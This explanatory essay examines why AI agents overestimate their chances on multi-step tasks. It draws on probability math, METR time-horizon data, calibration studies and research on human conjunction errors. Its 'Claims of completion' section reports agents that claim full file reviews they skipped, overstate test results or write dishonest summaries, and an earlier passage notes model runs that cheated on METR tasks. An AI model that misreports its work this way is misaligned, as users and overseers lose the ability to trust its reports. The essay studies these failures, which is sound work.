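# Why AI agents overestimate their odds of completing multi-step tasks

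## How do the odds of success fall as a task gains steps?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through repeated actions, such as running commands or editing files, and reads the results as it goes. ReAct, one of the simplest programs for running an agent, does little more than repeat this loop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses it for many of its tests. People now give agents jobs that would take a skilled person hours or days, and it is natural to ask an agent beforehand how likely it is to succeed. Agents usually give a figure well above their true success rate. People make a similar mistake when judging chains of events, and the two mistakes may have the same cause. Testing that idea requires comparing agents' answers with their actual odds of completing a task with many parts.

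Suppose someone asks an agent to add a "forgot my password" link to a shop's website. The agent has to find the login page's source code, write a form, store a temporary code in the database, email it to the user, and keep the site's existing tests passing. If the email never goes out, the form is useless. This is a compound task, meaning it succeeds only if all its parts succeed.

### Multiplying the steps

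Let the step odds be the probability that one step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did, and let the joint odds be the probability that all the steps succeed. The product rule connects them. For a task of n steps with step odds p₁, p₂ and so on,

joint odds = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses the two-step version, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), to test whether a model's stated probabilities could belong to a single coherent set of beliefs. The rule is exact even when the steps depend on each other, because the odds for each step are calculated given that the earlier steps succeeded. If a working form makes a working email more likely, the odds for the email already include that.

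If a task has 20 steps, each with step odds of 0.95, the joint odds are 0.95 to the 20th power, or 36%. An agent that rarely fails at any one step would therefore still fail at most tasks of this length. With the same step odds, it would complete a five-step task 77% of the time, a ten-step task 60% of the time, and a fifty-step task 8% of the time. To finish 20 steps nine times out of ten, it would need step odds of about 99.5%.

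### Recovery and dependence

Agents can read error messages and repair many of their mistakes, but that calculation treats every failed step as the end of the attempt. Suppose the agent catches 80% of its failed steps and retries each of these once, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988. This gain of less than four percentage points per step more than doubles the odds of completing all 20 steps, to about 79%.

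The 79% figure for retries is a high estimate, though, because an agent that failed by misunderstanding the request will probably misunderstand it again. If retries work only half the time, the figure drops to 54%. Agents also don't always fix the problems they notice. METR describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

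Multiplying the average step odds can also give too low an estimate when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose each step succeeds 100% of the time in half of all tasks and 90% of the time in the other half. The average step succeeds 95% of the time, so multiplying that average over 20 steps again predicts 36% success. But the easy tasks always succeed and the hard ones succeed 12% of the time, which makes 56% overall. The failures are concentrated in the hard tasks, where one attempt often contains several failed steps but counts as only one failed attempt. The product rule still holds, but the odds are not 95% at every step. Getting through the early steps is evidence that the task is easy, so across all tasks the step odds rise from 95% at the first step to 98.8% at the twentieth.

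What if nobody knows how the failures go together? Someone who knows only each step's overall success rate, without the "given that", can't compute the joint odds but can put limits on them, which probability theorists call the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, sum of the step rates − (n − 1)) ≤ joint odds ≤ smallest step rate

A task can't be more likely to succeed than its weakest step, which sets the upper limit on its odds. It reaches that limit when all the failures fall in the same attempts. It reaches the lower limit when every failure spoils a different attempt, so that the chances of failing add up. With five steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the odds of completing the task must lie between 75% and 95%, a range that might still be useful. With twenty such steps, the odds can lie anywhere from 0 to 95%, so the reliability of each step on its own is a poor guide to the odds of completing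 a long task.

### Success against task length

Most real tasks have no fixed number of steps, because people can divide the same task differently, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task, fits a logistic curve that predicts success from human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The same curve gives an 80% horizon. Both horizons are measured in human time, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

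These horizons have grown quickly. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks long enough to make the model fail. METR (2026) noted this shortage when it released the suite in January, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cheating added to the uncertainty. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's June figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

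Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that models remained weaker where the work called for judgment. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

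METR's trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through METR's analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons are also a poor guide to an agent's odds on real projects. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the ones those companies observed.

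### The half-life model

Forecasters also need to know an agent's odds on tasks shorter or longer than its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Under this model, the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

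This is the product rule with the same odds at every step and task length measured in human minutes instead of steps. If it holds, the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, the 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are series of steps in which any one failure fails the whole task, and that agents of the time were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. Human success fell more slowly. People completed about half the tasks at an hour and a half, and a constant failure rate would imply about 6% at twelve hours, but they still completed more than 20%.

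The model lasted less than a year in its original form. Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter to Ord's:

chance of success at length t = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ)

Here, s sets the scale and k determines how the failure rate changes during the task. If k is 1, the rate is constant, as in Ord's model. If k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result and withdrew the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

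The difference between the models matters most at high reliability. With k at 0.6, a task twice as long as the 50% horizon succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 25% under Ord's first model, which has a constant failure rate. But a task half as long as that horizon succeeds only 63% of the time, compared with 71% under the first model. For an agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon, the constant rate implies a 99% horizon of about two minutes, while the Weibull curve implies about seven seconds. METR's own logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. Ord concluded that these horizons are "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

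The failure rate need not fall while an agent works, even if the success curve makes it look that way. In the example that mixed easy and hard tasks, each task had the same odds of success at every step, yet the success rate across all tasks flattened out because the long tasks that succeeded were the easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that many of the curves that look like a falling failure rate are exactly what a mixture of constant rates would produce, and that some could even come from rates that rise within each task. When the curve has that shape, no amount of data on success against length can distinguish these explanations.

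METR's tasks are probably such a mixture. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

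Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information because they show how much success depends on the task and how much on luck. Zhao reanalysed METR's runs this way and found no evidence in any of the main analyses that the failure rate falls over the course of a task. For the five strongest models in the older data set, the analyses suggested that it rises. This interpretation assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task.

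The assumption failed when Zhao tested it on a chain of small calculations. At each step, a model multiplies a number by one value, adds another, and carries the result to the next step. The 24-step task was the first half of the 48-step task. Qwen3-8B, an open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. Three further experiments gave the same result. One of them used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 steps dropped by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew to 96. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. In the first experiment, the model did even worse on the second half of the task, and its success rate on all 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points below what Ord's squaring rule would give from the first 24.

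These were arithmetic exercises for two fairly small models, with no commands to run or files to edit, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. But multiplying step odds measured on short tasks can still mislead. The product is too high if steps get harder inside a longer task, while recovery from errors and mixed difficulty make it too low.

### Scoring a forecast

Stated odds are the probability of success that an agent or person reports when asked. A task with a 70% chance of success still fails three times in ten, so stated odds have to be judged over many tasks. Overconfidence is the average of the stated odds minus the actual success rate, in percentage points. Calibration is how closely stated odds match actual success rates, so about 70% of the tasks rated 70% should succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts forecasts into groups and averages the gap between stated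 odds and success rate, giving larger groups more weight, and 0 is perfect. Discrimination is the ability to tell tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success was rated higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three agents each forecast the same ten tasks, of which six succeed.

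| Agent | Stated odds | Overconfidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on five tasks (four succeed), 70% on the other five (two succeed) | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| B | 60% on all ten | 0 points | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 95% on the six that succeed, 85% on the four that fail | 31 points | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Agent A's stated odds average 80%, but it succeeds 60% of the time, so it is overconfident by 20 points. Its stated odds are off by 10 points in one group and 30 in the other, which average to an ECE of 0.20. The AUROC compares each of the six successes with each of the four failures. The success had the higher rating in 12 of the 24 pairs, the failure did in 2, and the ratings tied in 10. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

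Agent B gives the average success rate for every task, so it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user decide which of the ten tasks to hand over. Agent C is the most overconfident of the three, but a user who learned to distrust any figure below 90% would never pick a task that Agent C would fail.

Matta and colleagues make the same complaint about constant forecasts and add that calibration depends on both the forecaster and the set of tasks. For example, an agent that answers 56% every time is perfectly calibrated across the mixture of easy and hard 20-step tasks. On the hard half alone, where 12% succeed, the same answer is 44 points too high.

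## How far do agents overestimate their chances?

Language models overestimate their chances even on single-step tasks. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested this with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems that each require one function. They showed a model the problem, told it not to write a solution, warned that failing later would be a "very costly mistake", and asked only for its percentage chance of success. In a separate conversation, the same model wrote the function. Every model they tested, from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, gave estimates that were on average higher than its actual success rate.

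Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero for models such as Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1, because a model that reasoned first might solve the whole problem before estimating its odds. Stronger Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most models did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. Only the Claude models seemed to be improving at this, and most of them still did worse than several Llama and GPT models.

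Some of this discrimination may have little to do with self-knowledge. When Barkan and colleagues sorted the problems for another experiment, before GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out, they found 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. A forecaster with no information about its own abilities would still rank many of these correctly if it could recognise problems that are hard for any model.

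When a model overestimates its chances on a one-step task, the cause may be something other than a mistake in combining the odds of several steps. But one step can have several requirements. A function has to pass all its tests, so one that handles four inputs correctly and crashes on the fifth fails. A model could correctly estimate its chance of meeting each requirement and still overestimate its chance of meeting them all.

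### Forecasts during a long task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents forecast better once they have seen the code they have to change. They ran agents on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it estimated its odds of fixing the problem with the calls it had left. It gave a final estimate after submitting its fix. The researchers told the agent that some tasks might be impossible, and that the test measured the accuracy of its estimates, not its success.

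If an agent's estimated odds were well calibrated from start to finish, their average across the 499 tasks would stay at the success rate. The estimates for individual tasks would still change, rising on tasks that were going well and falling on the others. These changes would cancel out in the average, while the estimates became better at distinguishing tasks that would succeed from tasks that would fail.

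The study covered ten models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two, and all ten were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model, including Sonnet 4.5, the newest, grew more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident.

At first, the Sonnet models' estimated odds rose quickly on the tasks the agent went on to solve, which improved discrimination. But they also rose slowly on the tasks it went on to fail, and in the later steps discrimination dropped below its starting level. Several Sonnet models regained much of the lost discrimination when they reviewed the fix they had submitted. Discrimination improved step by step for all the OpenAI models except GPT-5.1 with reasoning. Barkan and colleagues had expected the reasoning models to do better, but o1 and the reasoning versions of GPT-5.1, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 did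 no better than the rest on either measure, and sometimes did worse.

The averages for late steps need careful interpretation because, after an agent submits its fix, the analysis carries its last estimate forward through step 70. The average at step 60 therefore combines current estimates from agents that are still working with the last estimates of agents that finished long before.

### A separate run as the forecaster

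In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one run of a model attempt a task and a separate run of the same model estimate the chance of success. The second run had its own instructions and only the information the researchers gave it. Because both runs used the same model, any difference between the estimates made before, during and after the work should come from that information and how the researchers asked the question.

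Before the attempt, the forecaster reads the task and explores the project's code, but it can't run or change anything. During the attempt, it reads the record so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it sees the finished patch (the set of code changes) and can explore the project with those changes in place, but it still can't run tests.

The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, where fixes change an average of 107 lines across about four files. It is a harder set than SWE-bench Verified. The table shows each model's actual success rate and the forecaster's average stated odds at each point.

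| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

In estimates made after the work, the three models were overconfident by 34 to 55 points. With only 100 tasks, luck could move the success rates by about nine points in either direction, far too little to explain these gaps. The errors also leaned toward optimism. Across all the models and methods, the forecaster gave 62% of the failed attempts at least a 70% chance of success, but gave only 11% of the successful attempts a chance below 30%.

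The agents' estimates were barely better than guessing at separating successes from failures. GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUROC of 0.62 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after it (0.46 to 0.70). Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.64 before (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after (0.42 to 0.67). Gemini 3 Pro had 0.53 before and 0.51 after. Gemini's forecasts before the work averaged 99%, so they could hardly vary from one task to another.

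All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work, when the forecaster had the least information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a tidy patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. The first forecaster gave 45%, warning that the agent might not find the exact name of an option inside Chromium, the software the browser is built on. The forecaster that saw the patch found its logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed. The slight advantage of forecasting before the work could easily be chance, because the intervals overlap almost completely and Gemini's figures rest on only 22 successes.

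### Why did confidence rise in one study and fall in the other?

Agents were overconfident in both studies, but their confidence changed in opposite directions as they worked. The Claude Sonnet models in Barkan's study grew more confident. In Kaddour's study, the average estimated odds of success fell at every checkpoint for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet", and it affected 71% of the attempts by GPT-5.2-Codex and 97% of those by Claude Opus 4.5.

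As the odds fell, their averages moved closer to the truth, but the odds did not become much more useful for telling successful attempts from failed ones. The average odds for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's odds fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points), and by the last checkpoint its forecaster was underconfident by ten points. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checkpoints, though the size of its drop on a task had no significant relation to the outcome.

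No model appears in both studies, so the difference in results could come from the models. Models can differ this much. In Barkan's results, GPT-4o's estimated odds fell while the Sonnet models' rose, on the same tasks and with the same prompts. But Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 come from the same developer and generation, so it would be odd if one reliably gained confidence while the other lost most of it.

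The forecasters were also in different positions. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent, which had just chosen its next move and was deciding whether its remaining calls would be enough. Kaddour and colleagues asked an outsider to read an unfinished attempt and consider whether the approach was sound, whether the attempt had found the root cause, and whether there were signs of confusion. A reader with that list will probably find apparent problems in any long record of trial and error, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

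Kaddour's own figures support this explanation. For the same 100 attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 gave average odds of success of 17% three quarters of the way through and 61% after the end. The last quarter of an attempt can change the odds on a particular task, but it can't raise the average chance of success by 44 points, because the share of attempts that will succeed is the same at both times. The average rose because the forecaster read an unfinished record the first time and a clean patch the second. In the same setup, changing only the instructions to tell a reviewer to look for bugs lowered the odds it gave by up to 15 points.

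The studies also track how far along an attempt is in different ways. Barkan and colleagues count tool calls, while Kaddour and colleagues use the share of the attempt that has passed. SWE-bench Pro has larger fixes and low success rates, so an attempt there may still look far from done at its 75% mark.

A newer experiment suggests that who gives the forecast doesn't explain everything. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight multimodal models, which take images as well as text, as agents in simulated homes, on tasks such as putting a key on a table. Before and during each task, the agent listed which requirements it would end up meeting and gave the odds that its list was exactly right. As in Barkan's study, the agent doing the task made the forecasts and could see its earlier figures. Yet its forecasts moved towards the actual results, as they did in Kaddour's study,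 although overconfidence was still common.

In the simulated homes, Yang and colleagues sometimes made an action fail, moved an object, or undid something the agent had already achieved. They gave no error message, but the agent could usually see the change in its next image. A coding agent, by contrast, gets no such evidence of whether its code will pass the hidden tests that decide its result. It can write its own tests, but if it has misunderstood the problem, those tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding and pass.

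Even with this evidence in view, the agents often reported progress when nothing had changed, and they missed many setbacks. Both mistakes made them more confident in the final result. They also overestimated how much they had done, and this error grew late in the task. A similar error may explain why the Sonnet models slowly raised their estimated odds of success on tasks they went on to fail. They may have counted each completed action as progress, whether or not it brought them closer to a fix.

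I suspect the evidence the forecaster sees and the wording of the question matter more than the choice of model.

 To check, someone would have to put the same agents through both procedures on the same tasks, which none of these studies did.

### Forecasts by newer models

Models released in 2026 still overestimate their chances. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to estimate their odds of completing each task from its description, before taking any action. The tasks took many steps at the command line, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. One of the three, GLM-5.2, is among the strongest models with freely downloadable weights, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model attempted each task 32 times, which gives much more precise success rates than one attempt per task would.

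| Model | TBLite: success | TBLite: overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success | Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

All three models gave lower estimates of their chances on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder set, but their estimates fell by less than their success rates. On one of its tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B failed every time.

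The larger model looks much better calibrated, partly because its higher success rate leaves less scope for overconfidence. A model that succeeds 73% of the time can be overconfident by at most 27 points, while one that succeeds 42% of the time can be overconfident by up to 58. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B were each overconfident by about half of their maximum. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by a slightly larger share of its maximum than Tmax-9B. Qwen3.5-9B was the most overconfident, both in points and as a share of its maximum. As agents get better at a fixed set of tasks, their overconfidence on those tasks will tend to shrink even if they get no better at judging their own chances.

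The gap returns on harder tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, for which it put its chance of success at 50% or more. Its stated odds averaged 61.7%, but it settled 10.3%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated odds and the result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The model scored 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

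Some of this gap comes from how the model chose its problems. It kept only those it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and a list chosen that way will include many whose odds it happened to overestimate. But a model with realistic forecasts would have had trouble finding 100 open problems that qualified. The model did tend to give higher odds to the problems it went on to settle.

Overconfidence also varies between developers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents on answering questions, a shorter task than most of those above, and recorded their stated confidence in each answer. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Sol rated almost every answer above 90%. Its few lower ratings in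 the buried version were a useful warning, since only one of the five answers it rated between 60% and 89% was right.

### Self-scores

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) mainly studied how agents handle time, but also asked agents to grade their own work. The agents had to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose source code they couldn't see. Hidden tests then measured what share of the program's behaviour they had reproduced. An agent that gives itself 80 on this scale is rating the quality of its work, which isn't quite the same as predicting an 80% chance of success.

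Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average, and their self-scores had little relation to their results. But the prompt had agents score themselves based on their "own sense of effort", which they could have taken to mean how hard they had tried.

After Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the work, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each of them a simpler question in a separate message: how well did you do? Sol still overrated itself, and on several runs it gave itself a score in the mid-90s when it had earned less than 50. Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than ten points. On two runs where it had scored 99.5 and 96.7, it gave itself 86.

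Opus 5 averaged about 97% on these tasks, which left it little room to overrate itself and may explain the apparent reversal. Its one bad failure, on a task to rebuild the programming language PHP, fits the older pattern. Both models recognised that the work had gone badly but still gave themselves about 70, when their real scores were 7 and 14.5. Because the wording and timing also changed, it is impossible to say how much of the difference from Opus 4.8 comes from the model.

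### Claims of completion

Most users never ask an agent for a percentage. They read its closing message, which usually says whether the work is done. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents worked on everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, and a database recorded what they changed. Agents that explicitly signaled completion reported success in 75.8% of their failures. On another set of tasks, the reasoning model Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate, at 79%. These rates cover only failures, so measuring overconfidence also requires knowing how often the agents succeeded. An agent that always reports success would have a rate of 100% even if it almost never failed.

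Agents sometimes report work that their own records show they skipped. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the Tara Research team asked twelve agents to review every file in a set. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left some files unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final message either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap, so more than half of all runs ended in a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. This failing differs from poor forecasting, because reporting which files it had opened didn't require the agent to estimate its chances.

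Other false reports look more like errors of judgment. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified false claims in coding agents' reports and found that 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In 56 cases, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that everything worked. One agent ran a test that never touched the services a program depends on, then promised that the program would start normally. Another agent was asked to put the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Its tests passed and it announced that everything was complete, but its code skipped the indexes whenever a table already had a certain kind of key.

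Developers report some progress on honesty in their system cards, the documents that describe their tests of new models. According to Digital Applied (2026), the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6% in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But in the card for Claude Opus 5, a month later, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

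An honest agent can still be wrong about its work, and recent models remain poor judges of code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had models accept or reject about 1,090 pieces of work. Fable 5 accepted 92.9% of the wrong work. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, accepting 77.0% of the wrong work and rejecting 7.8% of the correct work, which amounts to an AUROC of about 0.58. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40.4% of the wrong work, but it also rejected 58.4% of the correct work, so its verdicts were hardly better than chance.

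## How do people misjudge chains of events?

People overestimate the odds of a chain of events even when they know the odds of every link. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, found this by offering people choices between bets. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe three of the events people could bet on:

- drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red, which has a 50% chance
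- drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time, which has a 48% chance (0.9⁷)
- drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, which has a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷)

People chose between two bets at a time. Most preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on red in a single draw, and preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven draws. Both times, they bet on the less likely event.

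Nobody had to state a probability, but a person who prefers a bet on seven in a row to a bet on an even chance is acting as if the chain had better than even odds. A preference for longer games can't explain the choices, because people avoided the bet on at least one red, which also involved seven draws. The true odds of the chain are just two points below 50%, so the bets show the direction of the error but not its size.

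Other experiments measured the size of this overestimate. Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, studied situations where success depends on making the right choice at each of several stages, such as picking the transport for each leg of a journey. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, reports that people in their study put the chance of three 50% events all happening at 30%, when it is 12.5%, and the chance of three 25% events all happening at 11%, when it is 1.6%. Tversky and Kahneman cite another experiment by Cohen, Chesnick and Haran, published in 1972, as evidence that people generally overestimate such chances.

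In the summary of their reprinted first study, Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1982) mentioned older experiments in which many people seemed to add the chances at each stage instead of multiplying them. Adding can't have produced these estimates, because three 50% chances add up to 150%.

Tversky and Kahneman had a different explanation, anchoring, in which people start from a number already in front of them and adjust it too little. In one experiment, they spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it landed on, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% for those who saw it stop at 65, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

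The starting number can also come from an unfinished calculation. High-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320. Their median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order, where the first few products are small, gave a median answer of 512.

The obvious starting number for estimating the odds of a chain of events is the odds of a single step. The joint odds are lower, so anyone who adjusts too little overestimates them. Tversky and Kahneman thought this mattered most for plans. Developing a new product takes a series of successes, and people who anchor on the odds of each one will be too hopeful that the plan will work or finish on time. They will make the same mistake when they underestimate the risk that a nuclear reactor breaks down, because a reactor fails if any essential component does, just as a plan fails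 if any of its steps does.

### The Linda problem

The most famous experiment on this subject tests for a stricter error called the conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" to be more probable than A alone. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

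Statistical training doesn't reliably prevent this error. An essay titled *Conjunction Fallacy* recounts a similar problem about a man named Bill, whose description suggested he was an accountant and not a jazz player. Of 32 graduate students at Stanford's business school who had all taken advanced courses in probability and statistics, 83% thought it more likely that Bill was an accountant who played jazz than that he played jazz.

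Anyone who commits the conjunction fallacy has overestimated a conjunction, but people can also overestimate one badly without committing the fallacy. Suppose three independent events each have a 50% chance, and someone estimates a 20% chance that all three will happen. That estimate avoids the fallacy because it is below 50%, but it is still well above the true figure of 12.5%.

Fischhoff's participants made this mistake. Most of them looked at sets of three spinners, each a disc with a black sector and a pointer, and estimated the chance that all three pointers would stop on black. Another group got the odds of three events as percentages. The chance that all three events happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. About 45% of people broke this rule at most twice across the 12 sets they each judged, and another 27% broke it at least ten times. The table shows average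 estimates for the sets in which all three events had the same odds.

| Odds of each event | True joint odds | Everyone | Mostly obeyed the rule | Mostly broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 34% | 20% | 53% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 13% | 5% | 26% |
| 12.5% | 0.2% | 8% | 2% | 17% |

The people who mostly obeyed the rule did much better, but their estimates were still too high, by a factor of about ten for the rarest event. A long task leaves even more room for this error. A task with twenty independent steps, each 95% likely to succeed, has about a 36% chance of success. Someone who estimates 80% is 44 points too high but has not committed the conjunction fallacy, because 80% is still below the odds of any single step.

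People went wrong when they combined the odds. They judged single spinners accurately, giving an average of about 49% for the ones that were half black. They also made mistakes when they didn't have to put small chances into numbers. When Fischhoff gave people three blank spinners and asked them to colour in a 25% chance of winning, they coloured a little under 40% of each, which makes the real chance about 6%.

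Wishful thinking doesn't seem to be the cause either. People gave similar estimates whether or not they imagined winning $100 if all three pointers stopped on black. In another version, the spinners stood for the chances that a landfill would leak, that someone would be exposed, and that the exposure would cause illness. It made no difference whether the person at risk was a stranger or the participant. The stakes were imaginary, though, and hopes about a real project could well affect estimates more.

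### More experience with the parts

In *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, Beyth-Marom (1981) studied how people estimate the probability that several events will all happen. She varied whether the events were repeated or one of a kind, whether one event could cause another, and whether people answered in percentages or chances. People seemed to use different strategies in different situations, and all of the strategies led to overestimates.

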